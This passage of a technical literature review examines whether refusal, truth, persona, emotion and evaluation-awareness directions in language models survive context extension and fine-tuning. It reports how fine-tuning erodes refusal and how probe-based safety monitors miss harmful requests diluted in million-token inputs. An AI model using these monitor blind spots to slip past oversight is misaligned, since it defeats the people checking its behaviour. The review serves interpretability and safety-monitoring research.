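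The vectors from the end of pretraining, which missed both midtraining and the extension, had the largest average effect. If the extension had damaged the older vectors, these should also have done worse, so the differences in the table look more like variation between extractions than an effect of the extension. The evil vector may be an exception, but its three comparisons are not independent because all three use the same two vectors.

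The cosine between a persona vector and its counterpart in the final base model is about 0.3 at the earliest usable checkpoints and rises steadily after that. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that cosines between neighbouring checkpoints stay high throughout. This includes the last pair, which falls on either side of the context extension, though they plot that value without giving the number.

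They also emphasise that very early vectors still steer the finished model, which is true for sycophancy but a stretch for the other personas. Vectors from the first 100 billion tokens raised the Instruct model's sycophancy score by 3 to 8 points, compared with 7 for the final base model's vector. Evil vectors from the same period added 0.1 to 3.4 points, compared with 11.3, and impolite ones had no significant effect. Some weakening is expected, because a vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the final one has only 30% of its length along that direction. At the same strength, it therefore acts partly like the final vector scaled to 30%.

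A low cosine doesn't prove that a vector has stopped working. In the final base model, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil vector in three ways, from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues and from short stories. The cosine between any two of these vectors was below 0.5, yet each made the model more evil, by 10 to 13 points on average across the three kinds of text. But replacing the language model that scored the continuations left the cosine at 0.93 or higher for every persona. So a researcher who used dialogues on the original model and descriptions on the extended one would find a low cosine even if the extension had changed nothing.

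### The replication on Apertus

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the work on 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B, an earlier release in the Swiss family whose version 1.5 Xu and colleagues describe. Vectors extracted from the earliest checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens (1.4% of training), already increased evil and impolite behaviour in that checkpoint. Vectors extracted later in training again tended to have larger effects on later models. In the final base model, the impolite vector added 11 points when extracted at 210 billion tokens and 24 when extracted at 15 trillion. The evil vectors transferred least well to the Instruct model, where even the latest one added less than 5 points.

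This supports the general finding that persona vectors form early and persist, but it may not test context extension, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues don't specify whether the final base model comes after an extension of Apertus's context window. One pair of results suggests that the final base model differs from their last numbered checkpoint, at 15 trillion tokens. At the same strength, that checkpoint's sycophantic vector raised the checkpoint's own score by 12 points and the final base model's by 26. These scores are noisy, so the gap could also be chance.

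### New data and new angles arrive together

The rotary angles and the training data both changed during Olmo 3's extension stage, so either could have caused any change in a direction between the checkpoints before and after that stage. The extension was also mild, since two thirds of its data was short text from midtraining. Directions may be less stable in a model trained mostly on long documents.

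However, the change of angles is not negligible on short prompts. *ArchSpace* (2026) uses a YaRN factor of 8 for the same extension of an Olmo 3 design. With that factor, YaRN's temperature formula multiplies attention scores by about 1.46 at every distance. This would affect about four of the first 16 layers. Maruyama and Pace estimated their harmfulness direction within those 16 layers, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied most of their persona vectors there. The directions still seem to have stayed usable after 50 billion tokens of training, during which the weights could adapt.

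*ArchSpace* also shows that long-context training doesn't have to change the rotary angles. Its Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3 baselines were trained on the same kind of long-context mix at the same window length, but the Qwen3.5 baseline kept its original rotary settings. The two designs differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their concept directions to isolate the effect of changing the angles. Training the same Olmo 3 checkpoint on the same data with and without YaRN would isolate it.

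A fair comparison also needs to account for how much directions rotate during ordinary training. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a public set of measurements from 24 checkpoints across all three stages, gives an idea of how much. A Jacobian lens describes how a small change to the residual stream at one layer changes the stream at a later layer, which is also how a steering vector takes effect. For each of 32 fixed random directions near the end of the model, the lens gives the direction at layer 20 that affects it most.

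Two estimates from the same checkpoint, made with different texts, had a cosine of 0.987. Two checkpoints 1,814 steps apart, after training had converged, had a cosine of 0.974, so the vectors turned slightly even without context extension. The release gives no corresponding figure for the extension stage, and random directions may behave differently from concept directions. Raw cosines can also overstate similarity, because the residual stream carries most of any vector forward unchanged. The raw cosine between the untrained and fully trained models was 0.509, but it fell to 0.008 after subtracting the unchanged part.

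More checkpoints are available than these studies used. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists eight from the extension stage, from step 1,000 to step 11,921. Without training a new model, researchers could use these and the checkpoint from the end of midtraining to measure harmfulness and truth directions before and after the extension, and to see whether any turn happens early or gradually.

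## Truth, refusal, sentiment and persona directions after other kinds of fine-tuning

Researchers have compared concept directions before and after instruction tuning, safety training and reinforcement learning far more often than before and after context extension. Those three kinds of training don't change the rotary angles, and most of them teach a model to answer requests rather than continue documents. The comparisons can't show how new angles affect a direction, but they do show which directions change with further training.

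A direction may move mainly when training targets the behaviour it controls. If so, long-context training should hardly move the truth, refusal, sentiment and persona directions, because it targets none of these. A comparison of truth and refusal at first seems to support this.

### Truth directions survive instruction tuning

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with two models trained from it: Meta's Instruct version and a supervised fine-tune from the Tulu 3 project. They asked each model whether simple statements were true, such as that a certain city is in a certain country. Each prompt began with two true and two false examples. They computed the truth direction as the difference between the mean activations on true and false statements at the last token of the prompt. For each of six datasets, they estimated the direction from the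 other five and used it as a probe on the one left out.

The table gives results for the Instruct model. The steering effect is how far adding or subtracting the direction moves the model's answer towards complete certainty in the opposite answer, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (complete certainty).

| Dataset | Accuracy, own probe | Accuracy, base model's probe | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base model's direction |
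|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translation | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's probe is at most 2.3 points worse and on average 0.6 points better. The steering effects differ by at most 0.04. Results for the supervised model are just as close, and the three models' truth directions have high cosine similarity.

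Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on the cutoff, so this test can be harder to pass. The paper's formula labels a statement true when its dot product with the direction is positive, for every model tested. Unless the code centred each model's hidden states first, a large shared shift in them would have lowered the accuracy.

Du, Li and colleagues also copied individual hidden states from one model into another. They recorded a state while the base model processed a true statement and inserted it while a tuned model processed a false one. At the positions that store the relevant knowledge, this nearly always shifted the tuned model's answer towards "true". Copying from a tuned model into the base model often failed. The tuned models can evidently still use the base model's vectors, but they have also developed representations that the base model can't use.

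At the last token of these prompts, every model is about to output "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the truth direction may partly encode that word. A truth direction estimated on ordinary prose, where no such answer follows, might be less stable.

### Refusal directions do not carry forward as well

Du, Li and colleagues estimated a refusal direction in each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then added it to the hidden states while the model answered 100 other harmless prompts, and counted the answers that opened with a refusal phrase.

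| Direction added | Base model refuses | Supervised model refuses | Instruct model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Base model's | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| Supervised model's | not tested | 100% | 98% |
| Instruct model's | not tested | not tested | 100% |

The base model's direction hardly affects the Instruct model and has very low cosine similarity with the directions of both tuned models. Transfer was also limited in Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B.

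The 98% is more surprising than the 8%, because Meta and the Tulu developers tuned the same base model separately, yet the refusal direction from one model works almost perfectly in the other. Refusal training seems to have turned the direction to point a similar way both times.

Two features of the method may exaggerate the base direction's failure. The team searched all layers and token positions for the most effective vector in each model, so the base and Instruct vectors may come from different layers, and a low cosine similarity between them would then be unsurprising. They also added each vector at its original length, without adjusting for the length of the Instruct model's hidden states. Adding a larger multiple of the base vector might have produced more refusals.

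The vectors probably don't represent quite the same concept either. All of them separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Because the Instruct model refuses 98% of harmful test prompts, its vector also separates the prompts it refuses from those it answers. The base model refuses only 21%, so its vector probably represents harmfulness more than refusal.

### How a direction can turn while its features stay fixed

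Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this kind of change in *Feature Drift*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each vector is called a feature and ideally represents one concept. Autoencoders trained on base models reconstructed the hidden states of chat models about as well as those of the base models, but some features had become active on different texts. After tuning, certain features began to activate on harmful instructions, and interventions confirmed that these features control refusal in the chat model.

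This can turn a direction much as a change in the balance between attention heads can. If feature k has the vector d_k and an activation a_k that varies from text to text, the difference in means is

v = Σ (ā_k⁺ − ā_k⁻) d_k

where ā_k⁺ and ā_k⁻ are the feature's average activations on positive and negative examples. Fine-tuning can leave every d_k in place and still turn v by changing the activations. Suppose one feature stands for dangerous topics and a perpendicular one for apologies. If the differences in activation are 4 and 1 in the base model but 4 and 6 in the chat model, the direction turns by 42 degrees although neither feature has moved.

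*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) also reports strong alignment between corresponding layers of fine-tuned models, including Llama and Tulu, although a few concepts in one model had no match in the other.

New attention patterns could change feature activations in the same way after context extension. Feature drift is therefore encouraging for someone who wants to reuse a dictionary of features, but less encouraging for reusing a single difference in means.

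### Refusal also moves when training is about something else

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) provide the main counterexample to the guess about training targets. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 general instructions, none of them chosen to affect refusal. They re-estimated the refusal direction at several points and compared it with the original.

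The direction drifted in all three models. It moved most in the first of ten passes through the data, then drifted more slowly. The drift was strong in the layers near the output, though in Qwen2 it was even larger in the middle layers. The cosines are plotted but not stated in the text.

The models also refused less often. The next table shows how many harmful requests, many of them disguised or adversarially worded, received an answer without a refusal phrase. The penalty in the last two columns is a term that Du, Fan and colleagues added to the training loss to keep the refusal direction from changing.

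| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty | With the penalty and 1,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 61% | 20% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 71% | 38% | 9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 19% | 69% | 34% | 18% |

The penalty is α Σ |rᵀh′ − rᵀh|, where r is the original refusal direction and h and h′ are the hidden states of the same token before and during training. It keeps each training example's component along r close to its original value but lets the rest of the hidden state change. In these runs the penalty was strong at the start of training and then removed. The models learned the reasoning task about as well as they did when trained without the penalty.

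The penalty reduced both the drift and the loss of refusals, which supports the view that the drift contributes to the loss. This isn't proof, because a penalty on hidden states also changes other things the model learns. A milder penalty applied throughout training reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 answered only from 71% to 63%.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even without general instructions, which might target refusal directly by rewarding the model for doing as it is told. Training Llama 2 only on GSM8K's mathematics problems raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 6% to 51%. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K nearly quadrupled the success rate of attacks on models that had learned safety only during instruction tuning. Models that were also trained on safety material during pretraining were much more resistant.

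Older refusal directions can also remain usable. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that gives a model several refusal directions, found at different stages of training. In each of three finished models, four to six of these directions still made the model refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts when added to its hidden states, and two or three made it refuse more than 90%. These models were trained to refuse throughout, so keeping the earlier directions working would have helped meet the training objective.

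### Directions for evaluation awareness and reasoning

Evaluation awareness is a useful test case because developers presumably don't train for it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, estimated a direction for it from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator.

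Between the Olmo 3 base model and its post-trained versions, the cosine was 0.72 (a turn of 44 degrees) at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 (34 degrees) at 32 billion. Among the post-trained versions (after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reasoning training), the cosine was at least 0.998, a turn of less than 4 degrees. Nearly all the movement therefore happened during supervised fine-tuning, where Maruyama and Pace also found the largest turn of the harmfulness direction.

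The effect of steering with this direction grew at each stage, even though the direction hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning. A steering strength tuned on one model may therefore be wrong for the next, even when the cosine between their directions is almost 1.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) found that a reasoning direction moved much more in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The paper compared the original model with a public version trained on mathematics by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. The direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on 200 reasoning problems and on 200 factual questions. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after training averaged 0.453 across layers, with a minimum of 0.17 in the middle of the network. A new probe still separated the reasoning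 problems from the factual questions perfectly.

That perfect score doesn't show that the old probe would have worked, because Nabi didn't apply it to the new model. The two groups also differ in vocabulary, and a classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.991. Nabi also didn't train the second model himself, so its training may have differed from the first model's in more than the GRPO stage.

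In his measurements, the average cosine between matching hidden states was 0.76, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 in the context-extended Llama models that Dong and colleagues measured. Hidden states seem to have changed less in the extended models, although the two averages cover different models, texts and token positions.

### Steering vectors for mathematics transfer unevenly

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested steering vectors that were not differences in means. They kept the model's weights fixed and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They then moved the whole set of vectors from a donor model to a related recipient and calculated a normalised gain:

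gain = (accuracy with donor's vectors − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with own vectors − accuracy with none)

A gain of 1 means the borrowed vectors work as well as the recipient's own, and a negative gain means they do harm.

| Donor → recipient | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct → base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base → Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | no Math model |
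| Math → base | 0.32 | 0.74 | no Math model |
| Instruct → Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | no Math model |
| Math → Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | no Math model |

Vectors from a base model kept between 55% and 94% of their benefit when applied to the instruction-tuned model, and vectors transferred the other way kept about a third. Transfers involving the mathematics-specialised models ranged from useful to harmful. Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the directions, which fits the first row of the table better than the last two. A gain below 1 doesn't show that any particular direction has rotated, because the vectors for different layers were trained together and a mismatch at one layer can spoil the effect of the others.

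Another of their experiments is more directly relevant to rotary rescaling. They added a trained vector just before the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and traced how it raised accuracy. Feeding it into the query or key of any single attention head had little effect. The benefit came from one head's value pathway and from the feed-forward block, and a vector added after the attention step worked just as well. Rotary angles affect only queries and keys, so changing them should have little effect on a vector that works this way. Vectors added earlier in the network pass through many attention layers, where new angles could matter.

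### Little evidence on sentiment, more on emotion

No published study found so far follows a sentiment direction through ordinary fine-tuning. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) studied two finished Qwen2.5 Instruct models but did not compare them before and after training. Their results do show that a model's behaviour can depend only weakly on a direction that a probe reads easily. A probe using only eight emotion scores classified the sentiment of tweets with 89% to 91% accuracy. Removing the emotion directions from the hidden states lowered the models' accuracy by only 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points more than an equally large random change did. On film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points and not statistically significant. A sentiment probe could therefore still work after context extension even if the model's own use of sentiment had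 changed, or stop working even if that use had not.

*Robustness against Fine-Tuning in the Emotional Concept Space of Large Language Models* (Tachiya and Fushimi, 2026), a short Japanese study, comes closest to a before-and-after test. Tachiya and Fushimi trained a Japanese model with about 1 billion parameters to name the emotion in a text. They computed each emotion vector at the last layer by subtracting the average for neutral text from the average for that emotion. After 990 training steps, they found no significant change in how similar examples of the same emotion were, in the angles between emotions, or in how well linear probes worked.

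The effects of steering changed more. For joy, sadness and many other emotions, adding the vector raised the matching label's score less as training went on, though for trust and boredom the effect stayed about as strong. Tachiya and Fushimi suggest that training weakened the link between the emotion vectors and the output layer. They tested steering on only ten neutral sentences. They also don't say whether they re-estimated the vectors at each checkpoint, so the weaker effect could come from outdated vectors or from a real change in the model.

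In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotions in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They applied the same emotion probes before and after post-training and recorded activations just before the assistant's reply. Activations in the base and post-trained models correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Post-training increased activations for emotions such as brooding and gloomy and decreased them for playful and enthusiastic.

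These changes had a correlation of 0.90 between the two kinds of prompt, which is consistent with a shared shift. But Sofroniew and colleagues assumed that the vectors keep their meaning and did not measure whether the directions had changed.

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) tracks emotion vectors across pretraining checkpoints and finds that their cosine similarity drops suddenly around the time steering with them starts to work. The drop also tends to come earlier for emotions that become steerable earlier. This suggests that an emotion direction is likely to change when it becomes steerable. Most context extensions start from a model that is long past this point.

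For personas, the best evidence remains the Olmo 3 vectors that still steer the model after post-training. Sofroniew and colleagues cite a finding by Lu and colleagues that a model's default assistant persona draws on character types learned in pretraining. This finding fits the Olmo 3 result and suggests that post-training selects among existing personas more than it creates new ones.

### Does training move only the directions it targets?

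The cases so far fit the guess only in part:

| Direction and training | Did training target the behaviour? | What happened to the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, base to Instruct | Not mainly | Little change |
| Refusal, base to Instruct | Yes | Large change |
| Refusal, chat model trained on reasoning and instructions | No | Sustained drift |
| Evaluation awareness, base to supervised | Presumably not | Turned 34 to 44 degrees |
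| Evaluation awareness, later stages | Presumably not | Turned less than 4 degrees |
| Reasoning against recall, after GRPO | Yes | Cosine of 0.45 |
| Emotions, after emotion classification | Yes | Geometry unchanged, steering often weaker |

A direction estimated at the end of a prompt may turn when training changes what the model writes next. This conjecture fits more of these cases than the rule that training moves the directions it targets, since training moved two directions that it presumably did not target, and emotion training left the emotion vectors' geometry intact. Base and tuned models answer the truth prompts with the same two words, whereas a base model continues a harmful request as text and an Instruct model refuses it. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reply to every prompt instead of continuing it, which could explain why the evaluation-awareness direction turned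 at that stage and hardly moved afterwards. The conjecture can't be the whole explanation, because Shire and Kim's thresholds also failed after instruction tuning, even though their probes used an average over all the prompt's tokens.

*Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, describes experiments that built steering permanently into the weights of five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit weakened refusal and the other made answers shorter. After further training, the new behaviour faded when the training data contradicted it but otherwise persisted. Even where it faded, training had reversed less than 2% of the edit itself, and the models had apparently developed other pathways that reduced its effect. A direction can therefore remain in the weights after losing much of its influence on behaviour.

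### What this predicts for long-context training

Both rules predict that directions will move little when a developer extends a base model's context window, because the model continues documents before and after and has no new reply format or behaviour to learn. Persona vectors from before and after Olmo 3's extension differ only slightly, which fits this prediction.

The main reason to doubt that concept directions survive context extension is that the new position angles change attention whatever the text is about. Du, Fan and colleagues used small added matrices to update only the attention weights, and the refusal direction still drifted. Their training data were nothing like long documents, but the result shows that changing attention alone can move a direction.

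Refusal is most at risk when the model has already learned to refuse before its context window is extended, as with GLM 4.5 or the Llama-3-8B-Instruct model that Gradient AI extended. If training on a few thousand mathematics problems can erode refusals, then training on billions of tokens of plain text might too. Plain text might erode them less because it contains few exchanges in which an assistant complies with a request, but it also gives the model little practice in refusing. No published study found so far measures refusals before and after an Instruct model is extended on plain text, so the size of the effect is unknown.

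Adding safety examples to the training data helped in the experiments on reasoning data, but it may not be enough for the long inputs that context extension is meant to allow. *LongSafety* (2024) reports that training on a mixture of short safety examples and general long-context instruction data did not make models safe on long inputs.

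## Whether a direction estimated on short text holds on long inputs

A concept direction can fail on long inputs even if context extension did not move it. Nearly all the comparisons so far give the same short text to a model before and after extension, so they show only whether extension changed the direction on short text. But developers extend models so that they can process long inputs. A direction estimated on 50-token prompts might work equally well on short prompts in both models and still fail at position 100,000 of a long document. A two-by-two comparison separates these failures:

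| | Short input | Input longer than the original window |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Researchers estimate the direction here | No usable baseline |
| Extended model | Difference from the cell above: effect of extension | Difference from the cell to the left: effect of input length |

The original model can't be used to test a direction on long inputs, because it stops working there, and a probe that failed on its hidden states would show only that the model had broken down. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B inputs of 16,384 tokens, twice its window. Its perplexity rose from 6.7 to above 1,000. Attention to the first tokens, which normally receive a large share, fell from 0.47 to 0.005 in the last quarter of the input.

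Suppose a frozen probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on short text in the original model. In the extended model, its AUROC is 0.97 on short text and 0.80 on long text. Extension therefore lowers the AUROC by 0.01 on short text, and it falls by another 0.17 on long text. We can't tell from these scores whether the original model would have lost as much at that length.

A study can partly make up for the missing cell in two ways. It can choose a "long" length that still fits in the original window, such as 8,000 tokens for Llama-3-8B. Both models work at that length, so the study can measure all four cells. LongReD compares hidden states on 8K text in this way. A study can also rescale the original model's rotary angles without training it. This adds a row to the table for a model with the old weights and the new angles, which can process moderately longer text. No study found so far does either for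 a concept direction.

### Where position enters the hidden state

RoPE does not rotate the residual stream, but hidden states still contain information about absolute position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces the effect of absolute position on attention to two sources, the causal mask and the first token. The causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The tenth token therefore divides its attention among ten tokens and the thousandth among a thousand, so the same scores produce different weights. The first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state depends only on its own identity, and later tokens use it as a fixed reference point.

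Ruscio and colleagues measured how much predictions of attention improve when they use absolute position as well as distance. In 256-token texts, nearly all of the improvement came from the first 25 positions, and most of that from the first five. This held for Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

Token position can matter even for the short prompts used to estimate directions. If the harmful examples are about 12 tokens long and the harmless ones about 30, the difference in mean activations at the last token also includes the difference between activations at those two positions. Matching the lengths of the two sets removes this error.

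Dong and colleagues separate position from content by averaging. They write the hidden state at position t in text s as

h_t(s) = p_t + c_t(s),  where p_t = (1/N) Σ h_t(s)

The positional vector p_t is the average hidden state at position t over N unrelated texts. The semantic vector c_t(s) is what remains of the hidden state at that position in a particular text s after subtracting p_t. The experiments used about 32,000 texts and several versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and a context window of 2,048 tokens.

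In the version with RoPE, only the first few tokens had distinct positional vectors after the first layer. By the seventh layer, the vectors differed across the whole window. The positional vectors of later tokens seem to depend on those of the first tokens. Removing the position-dependent part of the first four tokens from the attention computation raised perplexity from 6 to above 1,000, while removing it from the tokens after them, up to position 256, left perplexity at 6.1.

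These results are consistent with the finding that absolute position mostly affects attention near the start of a text. A hidden state can contain information about position that attention hardly uses, and a probe may still detect it.

### How extension stretches positional vectors

Dong and colleagues applied dynamic NTK scaling to TinyLlama to see how extension changes the positional part. This method raises the rotary base only when an input exceeds the original window, and they used it without further training. For each position in the longer input, they looked for the original position with the most similar positional vector.

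| Input length | Stretch of the positional vectors | Cosine with the closest original vector | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the window | 2.05 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| 4 times the window | 3.75 | 0.96 | +0.76 |

With a doubled window, a token at position 4,000 has roughly the positional vector that the original model gives to position 1,950. The rescaled model mostly reuses the original positional vectors, spread over a longer range. This is encouraging for a probe tested across the whole original window, because positions beyond that window should shift its scores by amounts the test already covered. Testing only on 50-token prompts covers very few of these shifts.

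The stretching also changes positions inside the old window. A token at position 1,000 of a 4,096-token input now has roughly the vector that position 490 used to have. Dynamic NTK doesn't affect short inputs, but a method that always uses the rescaled angles could change them in a similar way. Long-context training could also alter the pattern, particularly in larger models.

### A positional shift with an unchanged direction

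This example shows how position can make a threshold fail without affecting the concept direction. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, and a probe uses the second as its score and flags any text scoring above 1. At every position, the semantic vectors average (0, 2) for harmful text and (0, 0) for harmless text. Scores in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5.

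| | Near position 50 | Near position 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Positional vector | (5, 0) | (8, 1.5) |
| Mean for harmful text | (5, 2) | (8, 3.5) |
| Mean for harmless text | (5, 0) | (8, 1.5) |
| Difference in means | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Harmless inputs flagged | 2.3% | 84% |

This is the shared shift from the earlier toy cases, except that its size now depends on position. The direction stays the same and the AUROC is 0.998 at each position, but the monitor flags most harmless long inputs.

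Unlike a constant shift, a positional shift can also lower the AUROC, because it moves the scores of long inputs more than those of short ones. In the example, the probe correctly ranks a short harmful input against a long harmless one only 76% of the time. A low AUROC on a test set of mixed lengths could therefore be mistaken for a deteriorated direction, when the probe only needs a separate cutoff for each length. Reporting the AUROC separately for each range of lengths avoids this mistake.

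The example assumes that the semantic vectors behave the same way at every position. Averaging doesn't guarantee this, because it assigns everything that isn't common to all texts to the semantic part. If harmfulness pointed in a different direction at position 50,000, the change would appear in the semantic vectors. Estimating the difference in means at several positions would reveal it.

### Dictionaries and probes on longer inputs

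He, Shu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of short-text features on longer inputs in *Llama Scope*. They trained sparse autoencoders (learned dictionaries of features) on Llama-3.1-8B with documents cut to 1,024 tokens, then applied the autoencoders to 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55. The error had stopped growing by about that point.

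The dictionary still worked fairly well at eight times its training length. Some of the extra error may come from a difference in subject matter, because the long documents were from a different collection than the training text. The test reached 8,192 tokens, only a sixteenth of Llama 3.1's context window. That is the full window of Llama-3-8B, so repeating the experiment on that model would fill all four cells of the comparison.

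In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested far longer inputs. They trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. They made long ones by placing harmful requests before, after or inside large amounts of GitHub code. They built long benign prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They set every threshold without using long inputs.

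| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

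The first probe averages its score over every token and missed nearly all the long attacks, as one would expect from dilution. A 500-token request that scores 10 points above the surrounding code would raise the average over 900,000 tokens by less than 0.006 points.

The second probe learns its weights the same way, but at test time it takes the highest moving average of the token scores. It missed only 1.7% of the long attacks. A direction learned from short prompts evidently still responds to a harmful request in an input of about a million tokens, but averaging over the whole input hides the response. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether the direction rotates with position, but their results suggest that any rotation is too small to make the probe useless.

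The second probe also flagged 13.6% of the long benign prompts. One possible cause is that a maximum over a million tokens has many more chances to exceed a threshold than a maximum over a thousand. Positional vectors could also have raised the scores. Comparing the probe's scores for similar harmless code early and late in the input would help distinguish these causes.

The attention probes learn which tokens to weight most heavily. The ordinary version missed most long attacks unless its training included long inputs, which made training 22 times as expensive. A version trained without long inputs did almost as well by computing the weighted average within ten-token windows and taking the highest result. So a probe that fails on long documents may need only a different way of combining its token scores. The probes that Shire and Kim tested also average over tokens, so they would probably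 miss a short harmful passage in a long document even if their thresholds still worked after context extension.

### Context can turn a truth direction

Long inputs also contain more content, which can affect a direction in ways that position alone does not. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared truth vectors for the same statement with and without an accompanying passage. The average passage length ranged from about 50 to 660 words across datasets. In four instruction-tuned models, the two vectors were almost perpendicular in the early layers and became most similar in the middle layers, but never coincided.

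Adarsh and colleagues also tried unrelated text with the same number of words, to separate the effect of content from that of length. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, passages that contradicted the model's knowledge turned the truth vector 18 degrees more than random Wikipedia text did. Relevant passages usually turned the vector more than random ones in the two larger models, but random text often turned it as much or more in the two smaller models.

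These angles probably overstate how far a difference in means would turn, because each compares vectors for a single statement, whose peculiarities would average out over many statements. Probes can also work well despite such changes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained truth probes on short factual statements. According to Adarsh and colleagues, these probes also worked on questions about a passage and on summaries.

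### A direction that reverses during a conversation

A much larger change appears in Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes/no questions with known answers and gave each one to Gemma 3 27B twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They trained a logistic-regression probe on the hidden state at the answer token to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. Their measure of success is a margin,

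margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, q a question, a⁺ its factual answer and a⁻ the other answer. A negative margin means that the probe generally ranks false answers above true ones.

In a warm-up experiment, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two deliberately wrong answers. After these three exchanges, the margin was negative on unrelated science questions. A similar probe for ethics also reversed. Perhaps the probes had learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true or ethical one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new factuality probe that also had to give the right result on opposite day.

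They then replayed two written conversations to the model. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. On basic science questions, the new probe's margin stayed roughly the same throughout. On questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative. The accuracy of the model's own answers changed in a similar way:

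| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The scoring treats the model's lack of conscious experiences as a fact, which is debatable. The chakras conversation is less open to this objection.

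The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues estimated another direction just before the answer. Adding it made the model more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation. It kept its usual effect in the consciousness conversation, so a successful test on one long input doesn't guarantee success on another.

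These reversals seem to come from the content and the role the model plays rather than from input length. The science questions came after the same conversations as the questions that reversed, so position can't explain the difference. In another script, where two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin rose and fell as the model switched sides, even though the input only got longer. Science fiction stories that the user requested and the model presented as fiction had much weaker effects than conversations in which the model played a part.

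Context extension can't explain the reversals either, because they happened within one finished model whose weights and rotary settings did not change. The opposite-day prompt is short enough to fit in almost any original model's context window. To test the effect of extension, one could run the same conversation through an original model and its extended version, at a length both can handle. If the margin reversed in both, extension would not be needed to explain the reversal.

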